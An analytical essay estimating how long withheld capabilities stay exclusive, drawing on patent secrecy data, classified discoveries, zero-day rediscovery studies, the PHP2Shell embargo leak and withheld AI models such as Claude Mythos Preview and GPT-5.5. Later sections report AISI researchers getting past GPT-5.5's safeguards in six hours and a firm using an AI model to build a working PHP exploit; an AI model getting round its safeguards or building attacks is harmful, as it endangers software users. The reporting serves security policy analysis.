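The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, a table of patent office figures, shows that officials lifted 81 secrecy orders in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Adding up the number of orders in force at the end of each year gives 30,574, which is roughly the total years of secrecy observed across all orders. Officials therefore lifted about 0.26 per cent of orders a year.

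Two less formal sources give figures for fiscal 2025. The patent attorney Hansen (2026), in *Your patent sucks*, reports 6,543 orders in force. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), an online article that includes figures from after its stated date, gives the same total and reports 102 new orders and 30 lifted. Adding the new orders to the official 2024 total and subtracting the lifted ones gives exactly 6,543, so the numbers are probably right. With 2025 included, the rate is 0.30 per cent.

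The rate was higher in the previous decade. The table adds figures from the Federation of American Scientists (2013) and from its later annual notices for fiscal 2015 through 2018.

| Fiscal year | Orders lifted | In force at year's end | Share lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 21 | 5,445 | 0.39% |
| 2015 | 36 | 5,579 | 0.65% |
| 2016 | 20 | 5,680 | 0.35% |
| 2017 | 28 | 5,784 | 0.48% |
| 2018 | 77 | 5,792 | 1.33% |
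| 2020 | 8 | 5,915 | 0.14% |
| 2021 | 0 | 5,976 | 0% |
| 2022 | 6 | 6,057 | 0.10% |
| 2023 | 27 | 6,155 | 0.44% |
| 2024 | 40 | 6,471 | 0.62% |
| 2025 | 30 | 6,543 | 0.46% |

If orders kept ending at the recent rate of 0.26 per cent a year, the median order would last about 260 years. At the 2018 rate, it would last 52 years. Neither figure is a sensible forecast for a particular invention, because a policy change can end thousands of orders at once, as it did in 1945. The end of the Cold War had a similar but smaller effect. The total fell from 5,909 in 1993 to 5,540 in 1994, so at least 369 orders ended in a year, which is more than 6 per cent of the total and over twenty times the recent rate.

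In the peacetime study, by contrast, the 2,121 patents with American owners had been secret for an average of 4.1 years, and most commonly for one year. But the sample leaves out the censored cases, meaning orders still in force when the researchers collected their data. The annual totals instead overrepresent long-lasting orders, since they consist largely of old orders that officials have already renewed many times. Officials probably lift some orders within a few years and renew most of the rest almost automatically, which would explain both results.

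Secrecy orders also vary in how much they restrict. A patent office notice in the Federal Register (2025) describes three types. The mildest applies to technology under export controls and lets the owner seek patents in certain foreign countries. It accounted for 355 of the 674 new orders between 2020 and 2024. Private inventors received only 76 of the 674. Most of the rest went to government employees and contractors, who would often have had to keep the invention secret even without an order.

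These figures don't measure how often outsiders rediscover a secret invention. An agency renewing an order has to decide whether the national interest still requires secrecy, but it doesn't have to find out whether a company in another country is already selling the invention. The annual totals could be the same even if outsiders had independently made half of the 6,543 inventions. The rate of 0.26 per cent measures only how often officials release a secret, so using it as the chance that a secret ends by any route would greatly overstate how long exclusive periods last.

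Release may not make an invention available to the public either. When the Federation of American Scientists asked whether any of the inventions released in 2018 had since received a patent, the patent office said it had no record of any. Some owners may have given up because the technology was obsolete or the company no longer existed.

### Classified discoveries with known dates

For a few famous discoveries, historians can date both the agency's success and an outsider's.

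#### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to agree on a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes that step. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second, private key that decrypts it.

James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed in a January 1970 report that such a system was possible in principle, but he had no practical way to build one. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had recently joined the agency, found a way and described it in a note dated 20 November 1973. His method relied on the difficulty of working out which two large prime numbers were multiplied to produce a given number.

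Outsiders soon developed similar methods. By the autumn of 1974, Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had a scheme for agreeing on a secret key over a public channel. Whitfield Diffie, at Stanford, thought of public and private keys in the spring of 1975 and published the idea with Martin Hellman in November 1976. In April 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found essentially the same method as Cocks, which became known as RSA.

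GCHQ therefore had the general idea to itself for just under five years and the practical method for about three years and four months. It acknowledged the work in December 1997, 24 years after Cocks's note and a few weeks after Ellis died. In August 1976, a third GCHQ researcher, Malcolm Williamson, had described another way to agree on a key, only three months before Diffie and Hellman published the same technique.

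The MIT group found its method about five months after Diffie and Hellman publicly described what such a method would have to do. Cocks also started from a clear statement of the problem, which Ellis had provided, and by his own account solved it in an evening. The difficult step was realising that such a system might exist. By keeping that idea secret, GCHQ probably also kept others from finding the method until someone else thought of the same problem.

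#### Differential cryptanalysis

Differential cryptanalysis is a way of attacking ciphers. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for patterns in how the encrypted versions differ. With enough pairs, these patterns reveal the key.

A team at IBM knew of the attack now called differential cryptanalysis by 1974, when it was designing the cipher that became the US government's Data Encryption Standard (DES). The NSA already knew about the attack. After talking to the agency, IBM agreed not to explain how it had designed DES to resist the attack, because an explanation would have revealed it and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries. Don Coppersmith, a member of the team, described the episode in an IBM journal in May 1994.

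The date when the NSA discovered differential cryptanalysis is not public, so the length of its exclusive period is unknown. IBM never had an exclusive period, because the NSA already knew the technique when IBM discovered it. Both organisations then kept it secret, much as Anthropic and OpenAI both held back their cryptographic findings in 2026. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, in Israel, presented the technique at a public conference in August 1990, about 16 years after IBM discovered it.

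One reason may be that academic cryptography was a tiny field in the 1970s. Another is that researchers mostly studied DES, the cipher that IBM had strengthened against this attack. Biham and Shamir's best attack on the full cipher, published a couple of years later, still needed 2^47 (about 140 trillion) chosen messages. Some other ciphers of the time were far more vulnerable to the technique. A researcher who tried an early form of it on DES could easily have concluded that it did not work.

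#### Laser guide stars

Turbulence in the atmosphere blurs images from telescopes on the ground. Adaptive optics corrects the blur with a mirror that changes shape hundreds of times a second, but the system needs a bright star close to the target to measure the distortion. Most of the sky has no suitable star. A laser guide star is an artificial star made by shining a laser into the upper atmosphere.

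The American military wanted sharper pictures of satellites and better aim for laser weapons. In the summer of 1982 the physicist Will Happer, working with JASON, a group of academics who advise the Pentagon, proposed using a laser to create an artificial star in a layer of sodium atoms about 90 kilometres up. The government classified the idea. The French astronomers Renaud Foy and Antoine Labeyrie published their own proposal for laser guide stars in 1985, and the United States declassified most of its work on them in May 1991.

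The idea was therefore exclusive for about three years, but a working system took much longer. Military researchers were correcting telescope images with laser guide stars by 1989. Two civilian researchers had made an artificial star above Hawaii in 1987, but they did not use it to sharpen an image, and astronomers still had no complete system when the military released its results. If the capability means a working system, the military held it exclusively for about two years from 1989, and that period ended because the military chose to release the technology.

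#### The fission bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks later. The Soviet bomb was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had described the design to a Soviet courier in June 1945, before the Americans tested it. The four-year gap therefore shows how long it took to copy the bomb with stolen plans.

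Soviet physicists also had their own design, which was lighter and more powerful, but Lavrenty Beria, who ran the project, preferred to copy a bomb that was known to work. The Soviet Union tested its physicists' design on 24 September 1951, just over six years after the American test. That interval is not a reliable measure of independent work either, because the designers had learned from the first bomb and used factories built for it. The historian David Holloway estimated that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years, which would put an independent bomb in 1950 or 1951 and the exclusive period at five or six years.

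Espionage saved the Soviet Union so little time because its main obstacle was making plutonium rather than designing the bomb. It had to find uranium, build a reactor to turn some of it into plutonium, and separate the plutonium chemically. Its first production reactor started only in June 1948. Some useful information was also public. An official American report published in August 1945 outlined how the United States had made its bomb material, and the attack on Hiroshima had already shown that a bomb was possible.

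Britain's experience supports the same conclusion. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but the United States stopped sharing nuclear information in 1946, and Britain did not test a bomb until October 1952. Although Britain had people who knew how to design a bomb, it took more than seven years, much of it spent building the plants to make plutonium. Harshaw's former employees reproduced its crystal in eight months because they mainly needed time and a furnace.

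American officials disagreed about how long their nuclear monopoly would last. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who led the country's wartime research, advised that a capable rival could catch up in three or four years. By July 1949 the intelligence agencies considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, which implied a monopoly of eight years. The Soviet Union tested one the following month. The protein researchers in Hill and Stein's survey, by contrast, overestimated how close their rivals were.

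### Secrets that outlived their exclusivity

The table lists the dates, and its last column gives the time from the next holder's success to official disclosure. These gaps are approximate where only a season or year is known.

| Discovery | First known holder | Next holder | Official disclosure | Gap to next holder | Secrecy after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | GCHQ, January 1970 | Merkle, autumn 1974 | December 1997 | Nearly 5 years | 23 years |
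| RSA method | GCHQ, November 1973 | MIT group, April 1977 | December 1997 | 3 years 4 months | 20 years 8 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM by 1974, NSA earlier | Biham and Shamir, by August 1990 | May 1994 | 16 years | Nearly 4 years |
| Idea of laser guide stars | US military advisers, summer 1982 | Foy and Labeyrie, 1985 | May 1991 | 3 years | 6 years |
| Plutonium bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949, with stolen plans | Existence in August 1945, full design never | 4 years 1 month | 77 years so far |

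In every case, the discovery remained officially secret after others had found it too. Counting until GCHQ's announcement would put its exclusive possession of the RSA method at 24 years, about seven times the true length. For differential cryptanalysis the error would be much smaller, because IBM disclosed its earlier knowledge within four years of the public rediscovery.

Agencies have reasons to stay silent after an outsider makes the same discovery. If an agency confirms that a published method matches a secret one, other countries learn that the method is sound and what the agency knew. A secret bomb design might also still help a country that has no bomb. But habit probably explains some of the delay, as it did for the wartime reviewers who preferred to be cautious. Officials are more likely to be blamed for releasing something harmful than for keeping an obsolete secret.

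As with shelved inventions, the known cases cannot give a rate, because they include only secret discoveries that outsiders also made and that were later declassified. If GCHQ had never released its papers, Merkle, Diffie and the MIT group would be credited as the inventors. The 1997 release would have been an ordinary declassification, with no gap to record, if no outsider had found the method by then.

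The gaps could be misleading. Suppose outsiders have a 3 per cent chance each year of rediscovering any given secret, and agencies release everything after 25 years. The true median time to rediscovery is nearly 23 years, and outsiders find 53 per cent of the secrets before release. A historian who collects only those cases will calculate a median of about ten years. A shorter period of official secrecy would make rediscovery appear even faster.

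A better estimate would start with every discovery that an agency classified in a given year and follow each one until an outsider matched it. For patents, someone with a security clearance could compare the 6,543 hidden applications with patents that other inventors have obtained since. The evidence on orders that have ended is less complete because government rules require the security review files to be destroyed ten years after an order is lifted.

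## Software flaws kept secret

Researchers have tracked a whole collection of one kind of withheld capability, the undisclosed software flaw. Intelligence agencies, criminals and security firms search widely used programs for mistakes that would let them take over other people's computers. Specialists call such a flaw a zero-day until the program's maker releases a fix.

Secret software flaws are better measured than any other kind of secret. There are thousands of them, and records often show both when someone found a flaw and when it became public. Second finders have a reason to come forward, because many software companies pay for reports and credit the people who send them. Publicly known flaws usually have identifying numbers, so it is easier to tell whether two people found the same flaw than whether they made the same invention. But people who collect flaws for spying or crime do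 not report them, so the second finder in the data is nearly always someone who wanted the flaw fixed.

### One group's stock over 14 years

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, examined 207 flaws from a private research group, called BUSBY to hide its identity. BUSBY had found nearly all of them itself between 2002 and 2016, and typically took about three weeks to turn a flaw into a working attack. Some of its members had worked for governments, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. RAND used the flaws as a stand-in for what a state might hold. More than half were still unknown to the public when the study ended.

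Ablon and Bogart analyzed the 127 flaws with sufficiently reliable dates, using a survival method that accounts for flaws that were still secret. The flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years. A quarter lasted no more than 1.51 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.53 years. Neither the type of flaw nor the program it was in clearly predicted how long it would stay secret, though the sample may have been too small to show a link.

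A constant hazard fits these figures fairly well. If secrets last 6.9 years on average, the hazard is 1/6.9, or about 0.145 a year, so a quarter of them should end within 2.0 years and a quarter should last more than 9.6. The close match at the long end is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ablon and Bogart calculated the 6.9 years from an exponential curve fitted to the same flaws.

The two quartiles do not depend on that curve, so they allow a fairer test. Under any constant hazard, the upper quartile is 4.8 times the lower. For BUSBY's flaws the ratio was 6.3, which corresponds to a Weibull shape parameter of about 0.85. The hazard therefore seems to have fallen slightly with age, as it would in a mixture of easy and hard flaws. The median life is between 4.2 and 4.8 years, depending on the curve used.

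#### Why 5.7 per cent a year is too low

RAND also reported that outsiders found and disclosed 5.7 per cent of the stock of secret flaws in a year. If that were the only way a secret ended, the average life would be 17 years. For the average to be 6.9 years, 13.5 per cent of the remaining secrets must end each year.

The way RAND calculated the 5.7 per cent explains at least part of the gap. According to Ablon's slides, also titled *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, the researchers counted how many of the flaws BUSBY held during a year had become public by the end of it, removed those flaws, repeated the count for the next year, and took the median of the yearly results. BUSBY kept adding flaws during the year, which lowers the figure because a flaw added in December had only weeks to be found. Using the median lowers it further if most of the losses came in a few bad years. For example, if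 losses over five years were 2, 4, 6, 18 and 30 per cent, the median would be 6 per cent but the average would be 12.

The same procedure gives 0.87 per cent for periods of 90 days, which would compound to only 3.5 per cent a year, and 40 per cent for the full 14 years. If the hazard were constant, the yearly rate would be the same whatever the length of the period. The survival curve is therefore a better basis for forecasts than the 5.7 per cent figure. Both count discoveries by anyone outside BUSBY, so the chance that any single rival finds a given flaw must be lower.

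#### What the study could not see

The study recorded when a flaw became public, so it could not detect a foreign agency that had found the same flaw and kept it secret. Ablon notes that the ideal study would compare several private stocks of flaws.

Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, points out that critics of government stockpiling worry most about this hidden overlap. It could be smaller than the overlap with public discoveries, because rival agencies may be searching different systems. The study also doesn't cover theft, which is how a group called the Shadow Brokers got the NSA hacking tools it published.

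Logan Brown, the head of Exodus Intelligence, which sells zero-days, thought RAND's average was far too long. Brown told Motherboard that the average was closer to one year, with a range of one month to three years. Brown gave no data, and a flaw sold to several customers is more exposed than one kept in a private stock. But Brown said the industry had grown very quickly in the previous five years. If so, an average over 14 years would overstate how long a new flaw was likely to last in 2017. Ablon lists changes over time among the questions that still need study.

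### Counting repeated reports

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found much more rediscovery. They searched the records of four open-source programs for flaws that at least two parties had reported. The programs were the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic. They counted only serious flaws, except in OpenSSL, where they also counted medium-severity ones.

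Their figures changed several times in 2017. The table compares the final version, from October, with one that Herr, Ablon and colleagues showed at the Black Hat security conference that year.

| Program | Flaws, final version | Reported more than once | Share, final version | Share, Black Hat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% | 6.2% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% | 21.9% |
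| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% | 17.1% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% | 10.1% |

The main error concerned Chrome. In the original paper, the researchers had relied on labels in Chrome's database that marked some reports as duplicates, but many of those came from Google's automatic testing system finding the same flaw twice, or from one person sending several reports. After checking the records by hand, they kept only cases with two different finders, and Chrome's rate fell by about three percentage points from the original paper's figure. Within a few months, the team had estimated the rate at about 14, 6 and 11 per cent, depending on how they cleaned much the same records.

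OpenSSL's low rediscovery rate is probably wrong for a different reason. The Heartbleed flaw had been in OpenSSL for years when a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm independently found it within days of each other in 2014. OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher, so the count omits the best-known rediscovery in the field.

### Why the two studies disagree

Herr and colleagues describe their rates as the chance of rediscovery within a year, and disagree with RAND's lower figure. The gap is larger over three months. Within that time of the first report, second finders had reported 9.5 per cent of the Chrome flaws and 20.2 per cent of the Android ones. RAND's figure for 90 days was 0.87 per cent, less than a tenth of either rate.

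Part of the difference comes from which flaws each study included. BUSBY, a group of specialists, collected flaws it could use in attacks, mostly in programs whose code is not public. Herr and colleagues studied programs whose code anyone can read, and companies pay the public to search that code for flaws. BUSBY's stock may also have contained few easy-to-find flaws, because other people would have reported many of them first.

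The most dangerous flaws also seem harder to find. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9 per cent of flaws in its most severe category had more than one finder, compared with 28.1 per cent in the next most severe. In science, by contrast, important results attract more rivals. A biologist can choose to work on an important protein, but someone searching a program cannot know in advance which mistakes it contains.

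The studies also defined a match differently. RAND compared one private stock of flaws with all those that became public. Herr and colleagues counted any two parties that found the same flaw, even if one was Google's own testing system and both had used the same tool. They acknowledge that some finders may not have been fully independent. When well-known researchers report a series of flaws in one program, others learn that it is worth searching, so some later finds are closer to imitation.

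The limited time for a second report is harder to allow for. Few people report a flaw after its fix is public, so Herr and colleagues could detect a second finder only between the first report and the fix. If a company fixed a flaw after six weeks with no second report, the researchers counted it as never rediscovered, even though someone might have found it later. This makes their rediscovery rate too low.

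Correcting for this could change the result greatly. Second finders reported 6.9 per cent of the Chrome flaws within a month. At that pace they would have found 58 per cent in a year, but they found about 10 per cent. The pace may have dropped because they found the easy flaws first, or because most of the others were fixed before a second finder could report them. Separating these explanations would require knowing how many flaws remained unfixed at each point.

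RAND's survival curve applies better to a skilled group that keeps hard-to-find flaws to itself. The first-month rates in Herr and colleagues' data are more relevant to a flaw in a popular open-source program that many people are searching, and they suggest that only the first finder would know about such a flaw for a period of months. Neither study covers the period since AI models began doing much of the searching.

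### AI models that find the same flaws

A person who finds a flaw in an open-source program usually reports it privately to its maintainers, the people who look after the code. Both sides then keep it secret for an agreed period, called an embargo, while the maintainers write a fix. The secrecy is meant to help defenders, and it works only if nobody else finds the flaw before the embargo ends.

In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, a maintainer who coordinates security reports for several large projects, questioned whether coordinated disclosure still works. Stanley's thread on an open-source security mailing list, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), described a flood of reports from people using AI models. Stanley was tempted to assume that anyone else could easily find whatever a model had found, in which case an embargo would mostly keep the flaw secret from the people who needed to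 protect themselves. Stanley added the next day that the projects already limited embargoes to 90 days and were struggling to handle so many reports in private.

Clemens Lang, of the software company Red Hat, replied that several independent groups using AI models were reporting the same flaws before the embargo ended. Three weeks later Douglas Bagnall, a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, wrote that "maybe a third" of its valid security flaws were being reported more than once. The invalid reports all seemed to differ, so the repeats were probably not just models making the same mistakes.

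Bagnall's figure of one third is an impression from one project and has no time period attached. If a third of flaws had a second finder within 90 days, and the rate of rediscovery was constant, the median time to a second finder would be about five months. BUSBY's flaws had a median life of more than four years. This comparison exaggerates how much has changed, because the Samba figure covers flaws that somebody has just found and reported, while a collection like BUSBY's could still contain flaws that current models miss.

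The company ROI AI challenged these accounts most directly. It told the list that it had seen little evidence of duplicates, and said nobody had yet called any of its dozen or so reports to one large project a duplicate. If a third of that project's flaws had several finders, the chance of a dozen reports without a duplicate would be less than 1 per cent. At the 12.7 per cent that Herr and colleagues found, it would be about 20 per cent. The company's experience is some evidence that Samba's rate does not apply everywhere, although the project may not have finished checking the reports. ROI AI, which wrote from its sales address, also had a commercial interest in defending reports made with AI.

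Several people are likely to find the same flaw if many are asking the same few AI models similar questions. Once a widely used model improves, they may all find it at almost the same time.

People on the list disagreed about embargoes. Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, pointed to maintainers of the Linux operating system and of the software that looks up internet addresses, who seemed to share Stanley's doubts. ROI AI argued that publishing reports immediately would help attackers and put more pressure on maintainers. Bagnall made a narrower case for secrecy, arguing that AI models also make it easier to work out an attack from a published fix, so everyone who distributes a program needs to release the fix at the same time.

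Attackers were using a flaw in WordPress, which runs many of the world's websites, roughly 90 minutes after the fix came out on 17 July 2026, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). This supports Bagnall's point. Some secrecy before a fix is therefore still useful even if someone else is likely to find the flaw, but every extra week of preparation gives that person more time.

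### The PHP leak

Three months later, an embargo on two flaws in PHP failed just before it was due to end. About 70 per cent of websites use PHP, a programming language, and the flaws had been in it for more than a decade. PHP's developers had known about one of them since 2024. Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that the problems found that year went unfixed because nobody could use them in an attack. Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure* that the developers also could not agree on a fix.

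In early August 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to turn the PHP flaws nicknamed PHP2Shell into a working attack. Pearlman (2026) says in the newsletter article *PHP2Shell* that a small group then kept this secret for about ten weeks. The fix took that long partly because it changed about 200 files. Reports of flaws in PHP go to a small team of volunteers and contractors, which has many other reports to handle.

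The secret came out in several ways. On 20 October someone posted the flaws' identifying numbers on the forum Hacker News. The post soon disappeared, but screenshots had already spread. Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack, and another security firm, watchTowr, publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. The following morning Chainguard, a software supplier, released versions of PHP that already contained the fix.

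Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, says that PHP responded by releasing the fixes a day early, on 21 October. Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, gives 21 October as the planned date, probably because PHP had already moved the release when the article appeared. The embargo therefore held until two days before PHP had meant it to end.

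If 1,000 people had known about the flaws for ten weeks, the lowest leak rate in Grimes's model would give less than a one in 1,000 chance that any of them would talk. But his whistleblowers had to risk their jobs. The people who knew about PHP's flaws expected them to be public within days, and some had customers to protect or an audience waiting for the news.

Someone may have had the attack before these events. Amazon recorded an attempt to use it on 17 October, four days before the fixes, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The attempt could have been the result of independent rediscovery, an earlier leak or a test by someone in the group. Chainguard's chief executive cited reports of attacks to justify releasing the fix early, but Barnes's *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (2026) argues that those reports do not hold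 up.

Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that widespread attempts to exploit the flaws began only after the fixes were out. Whittaker concluded at the end of October that website owners had largely avoided a wave of attacks. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the alarm had been excessive. The leak revealed that the flaws existed and roughly which versions they affected, but most of the technical details in circulation were wrong, according to Daubois. Calif's video might still have helped a skilled attacker.

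### How far flaws resemble other secrets

The PHP case also shows that a new tool can shorten the life of old secrets. People knew about one of the flaws for two years but thought it harmless until a better model made it usable. A holder who judged the hazard by those two years would have badly underestimated it. A new tool could likewise expose any secret that is safe only because the search is too laborious for rivals, such as a chemical process they could find by testing enough combinations.

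Software flaws are also a poor model for larger capabilities because searching for one takes only skill and a computer. An exclusive period estimated from rediscovery rates for flaws would therefore be too short for a capability that requires a plutonium plant or a very large computing centre.

Studies of rediscovery could also overstate how long a withheld capability stays exclusive. RAND and Herr and colleagues studied when someone else found the same flaw, but an attacker can use any flaw that works. Ablon suggests that the rediscovery rate may be low either because flaws are hard to find or because programs contain very many of them. In the second case, a flaw might stay secret for ten years while other people break into the same program every few months through different flaws. Similarly, a rival AI developer can build a model that finds flaws as well as Claude Mythos Preview without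 reproducing it exactly, so the time until a substitute appears matters more than the time until an exact copy does.

The largest difference between a secret software flaw and a model's general ability to find flaws is that a software company can remove the flaw. Once users install the fix, nobody can exploit the flaw on those machines, including anyone who found it independently or stole it. Removal can take several attempts. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP had to repair an incomplete fix in November. A fix also doesn't protect machines that nobody updates. But a finder who reports a flaw needs to keep it secret only until the fix is ready, usually for no more than a few months. By contrast, nobody can issue a fix that removes the general ability from every model that has it. Someone who withholds that ability can use the time to repair individual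 programs, but the ability will still be dangerous wherever flaws remain when a second developer gets it.

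## AI models and findings that were held back

AI developers have withheld models from the public since at least 2019. In the best-documented cases, outsiders can tell when a model was announced and when something equivalent appeared, but rarely when the developer first had the capability.

### GPT-2, image generators and AlphaFold 3

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually convincing text, on 14 February 2019. It published a small version but held back the full one, partly because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes how OpenAI changed its mind in May and began releasing larger versions in stages. OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement.

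Other people replicated GPT-2 before OpenAI released the full model. In August 2019, OpenAI said it had spoken to more than five groups that had done so. On 22 August, 189 days after OpenAI announced GPT-2, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model of the same size that anyone could download. They estimated that the computing time cost about $50,000. GPT-2 was fairly easy to imitate because OpenAI had described its design in a paper. The engineer Chip Huyen, quoted by The Decoder, doubted at the time that the staged release was much use because the work was "very easily replicable".

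When OpenAI finally released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The release also had little downside for OpenAI, since a close equivalent had already been available for 75 days.

On 6 April 2022, OpenAI showed DALL-E 2, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions, and admitted users from a waiting list. Google announced a similar model, Imagen, on 23 May but released neither the model nor a public demonstration, citing possible misuse and social biases in the training data. Google said that people preferred Imagen's pictures to DALL-E 2's, but it was never the only company with the general capability.

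On 22 August, 91 days after Google announced Imagen, the start-up Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which ran on a good home computer. It was a substitute for Imagen rather than a copy: it followed written instructions less reliably, and its method came from academic work published in December 2021, before anyone outside Google had heard of Imagen. OpenAI dropped its waiting list 37 days after Stable Diffusion's release. It credited better safety filters, but by then a waiting list could only send people to a competitor. Google did not let the general public make pictures freely until late 2023. It had withheld its model for well over a year, but the public had a comparable one after three months.

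AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind, predicts how proteins fit together with drugs, DNA and other molecules. DeepMind had a working version by 31 October 2023, when it published some early results. The full paper appeared in *Nature* on 8 May 2024 without the code. Scientists could run a limited number of predictions a day through a website, but only for non-commercial work. DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs uses AlphaFold 3 to design drugs, which gave the group a commercial reason to hold back. After many scientists protested, DeepMind promised the code to academics within six months and released it on 11 November, 187 days after the paper.

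The start-up Chai Discovery had already released a comparable model, Chai-1, on 9 September. It solved 77 per cent of a standard set of drug-binding problems, compared with 76 per cent for AlphaFold 3. Unlike DeepMind, Chai also let companies use its website for drug discovery. Drug companies therefore waited 124 days from the AlphaFold 3 paper, or about ten months from the first evidence that DeepMind had the capability.

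DeepMind's paper had described the method in detail, as OpenAI's had for GPT-2. These developers withheld a product but published most of how to build it, so their cases provide little evidence of how long an unpublished method would stay secret.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic gave competitors much less to work from. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it published test results and examples of the software flaws the model had found, but no account of how to build it. (One of Anthropic's founders, Jack Clark, had been the OpenAI policy director who explained the GPT-2 decision to the public.)

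The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had access to Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI thinks the 32-step attack would take a human expert 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against well-protected systems.

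On 30 April, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports expert-task scores of 71.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error. The next-best public models scored far lower, at 52.4 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 48.6 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 also completed the simulated network attack in two of ten attempts.

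These scores are imprecise. AISI's figure for Mythos Preview fell from 73 to 68.6 per cent between its two reports, a larger difference than the one between the two companies' models. Still, GPT-5.5 was clearly much closer to Mythos Preview than to any earlier model.

GPT-5.5 was already on sale through ChatGPT, so within 23 days of Anthropic's announcement on 7 April, a rival had released a model that matched the tested version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff first had an early version on 24 February, so the exclusive period was at most 65 days. It was probably shorter, because OpenAI must have had GPT-5.5 for some time before selling it. OpenAI was also too far along by 7 April to have started in response to the announcement, so this looks like parallel development rather than imitation.

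GPT-5.5's safeguards were meant to refuse malicious requests, so ordinary customers did not officially get its full hacking ability. AISI's researchers found a way past the safeguards in six hours. OpenAI then updated them, but AISI could not confirm that the final version worked. Axios reported on 7 May, in *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026), that OpenAI kept a more permissive version of the model for vetted cyber defenders.

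#### The later version

The Decoder suggested that, given these results, Anthropic's extra caution had been unnecessary. Two weeks later, the comparison changed when AISI published results for a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's model, a version saved later in its development. The results appear in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which Shah (2026) dates to 13 May in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The newer checkpoint completed the network attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, of an attack on an industrial plant, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

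With only ten attempts, even if the two models were equally good, Mythos Preview would lead by at least six to three nearly one time in five, and by three to nothing about one time in ten. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) provides better evidence, combining about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack.

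Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that two versions of Mythos Preview had been confused. The early version, which some testers had used, was very close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger, about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of one to five.

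As a rough estimate from these figures, a competitor on the trend line would have caught up with the April version in early November 2026. A competitor that stayed three months ahead of the trend, as OpenAI was with GPT-5.5, would have caught up in early August, four months after the announcement. The two ranges overlap, so the true lead could have been anywhere from a few weeks to most of a year. Logan Graham's forecast that rivals would release similar models in six to 18 months was much too long for the early version, but perhaps only slightly too long for the April one.

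The example also shows why it is hard to date when a competitor matches a withheld model. Anthropic kept improving Mythos Preview, so OpenAI was catching up with a version that Anthropic's partners had already stopped using. The date when GPT-5.5 matched "Mythos" therefore depends on the week in which a tester got access.

### The claim that small models could already do it

Within days of the announcement, the security company AISLE argued that much of the capability had never been exclusive. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort isolated the code containing flaws that Anthropic had used as examples and gave it to eight small, cheap models, most of which anyone could download. All eight recognised the flaw in Anthropic's main example. On a subtler, 27-year-old flaw, the results ranged from a nearly complete analysis to a confident statement that the code was safe.

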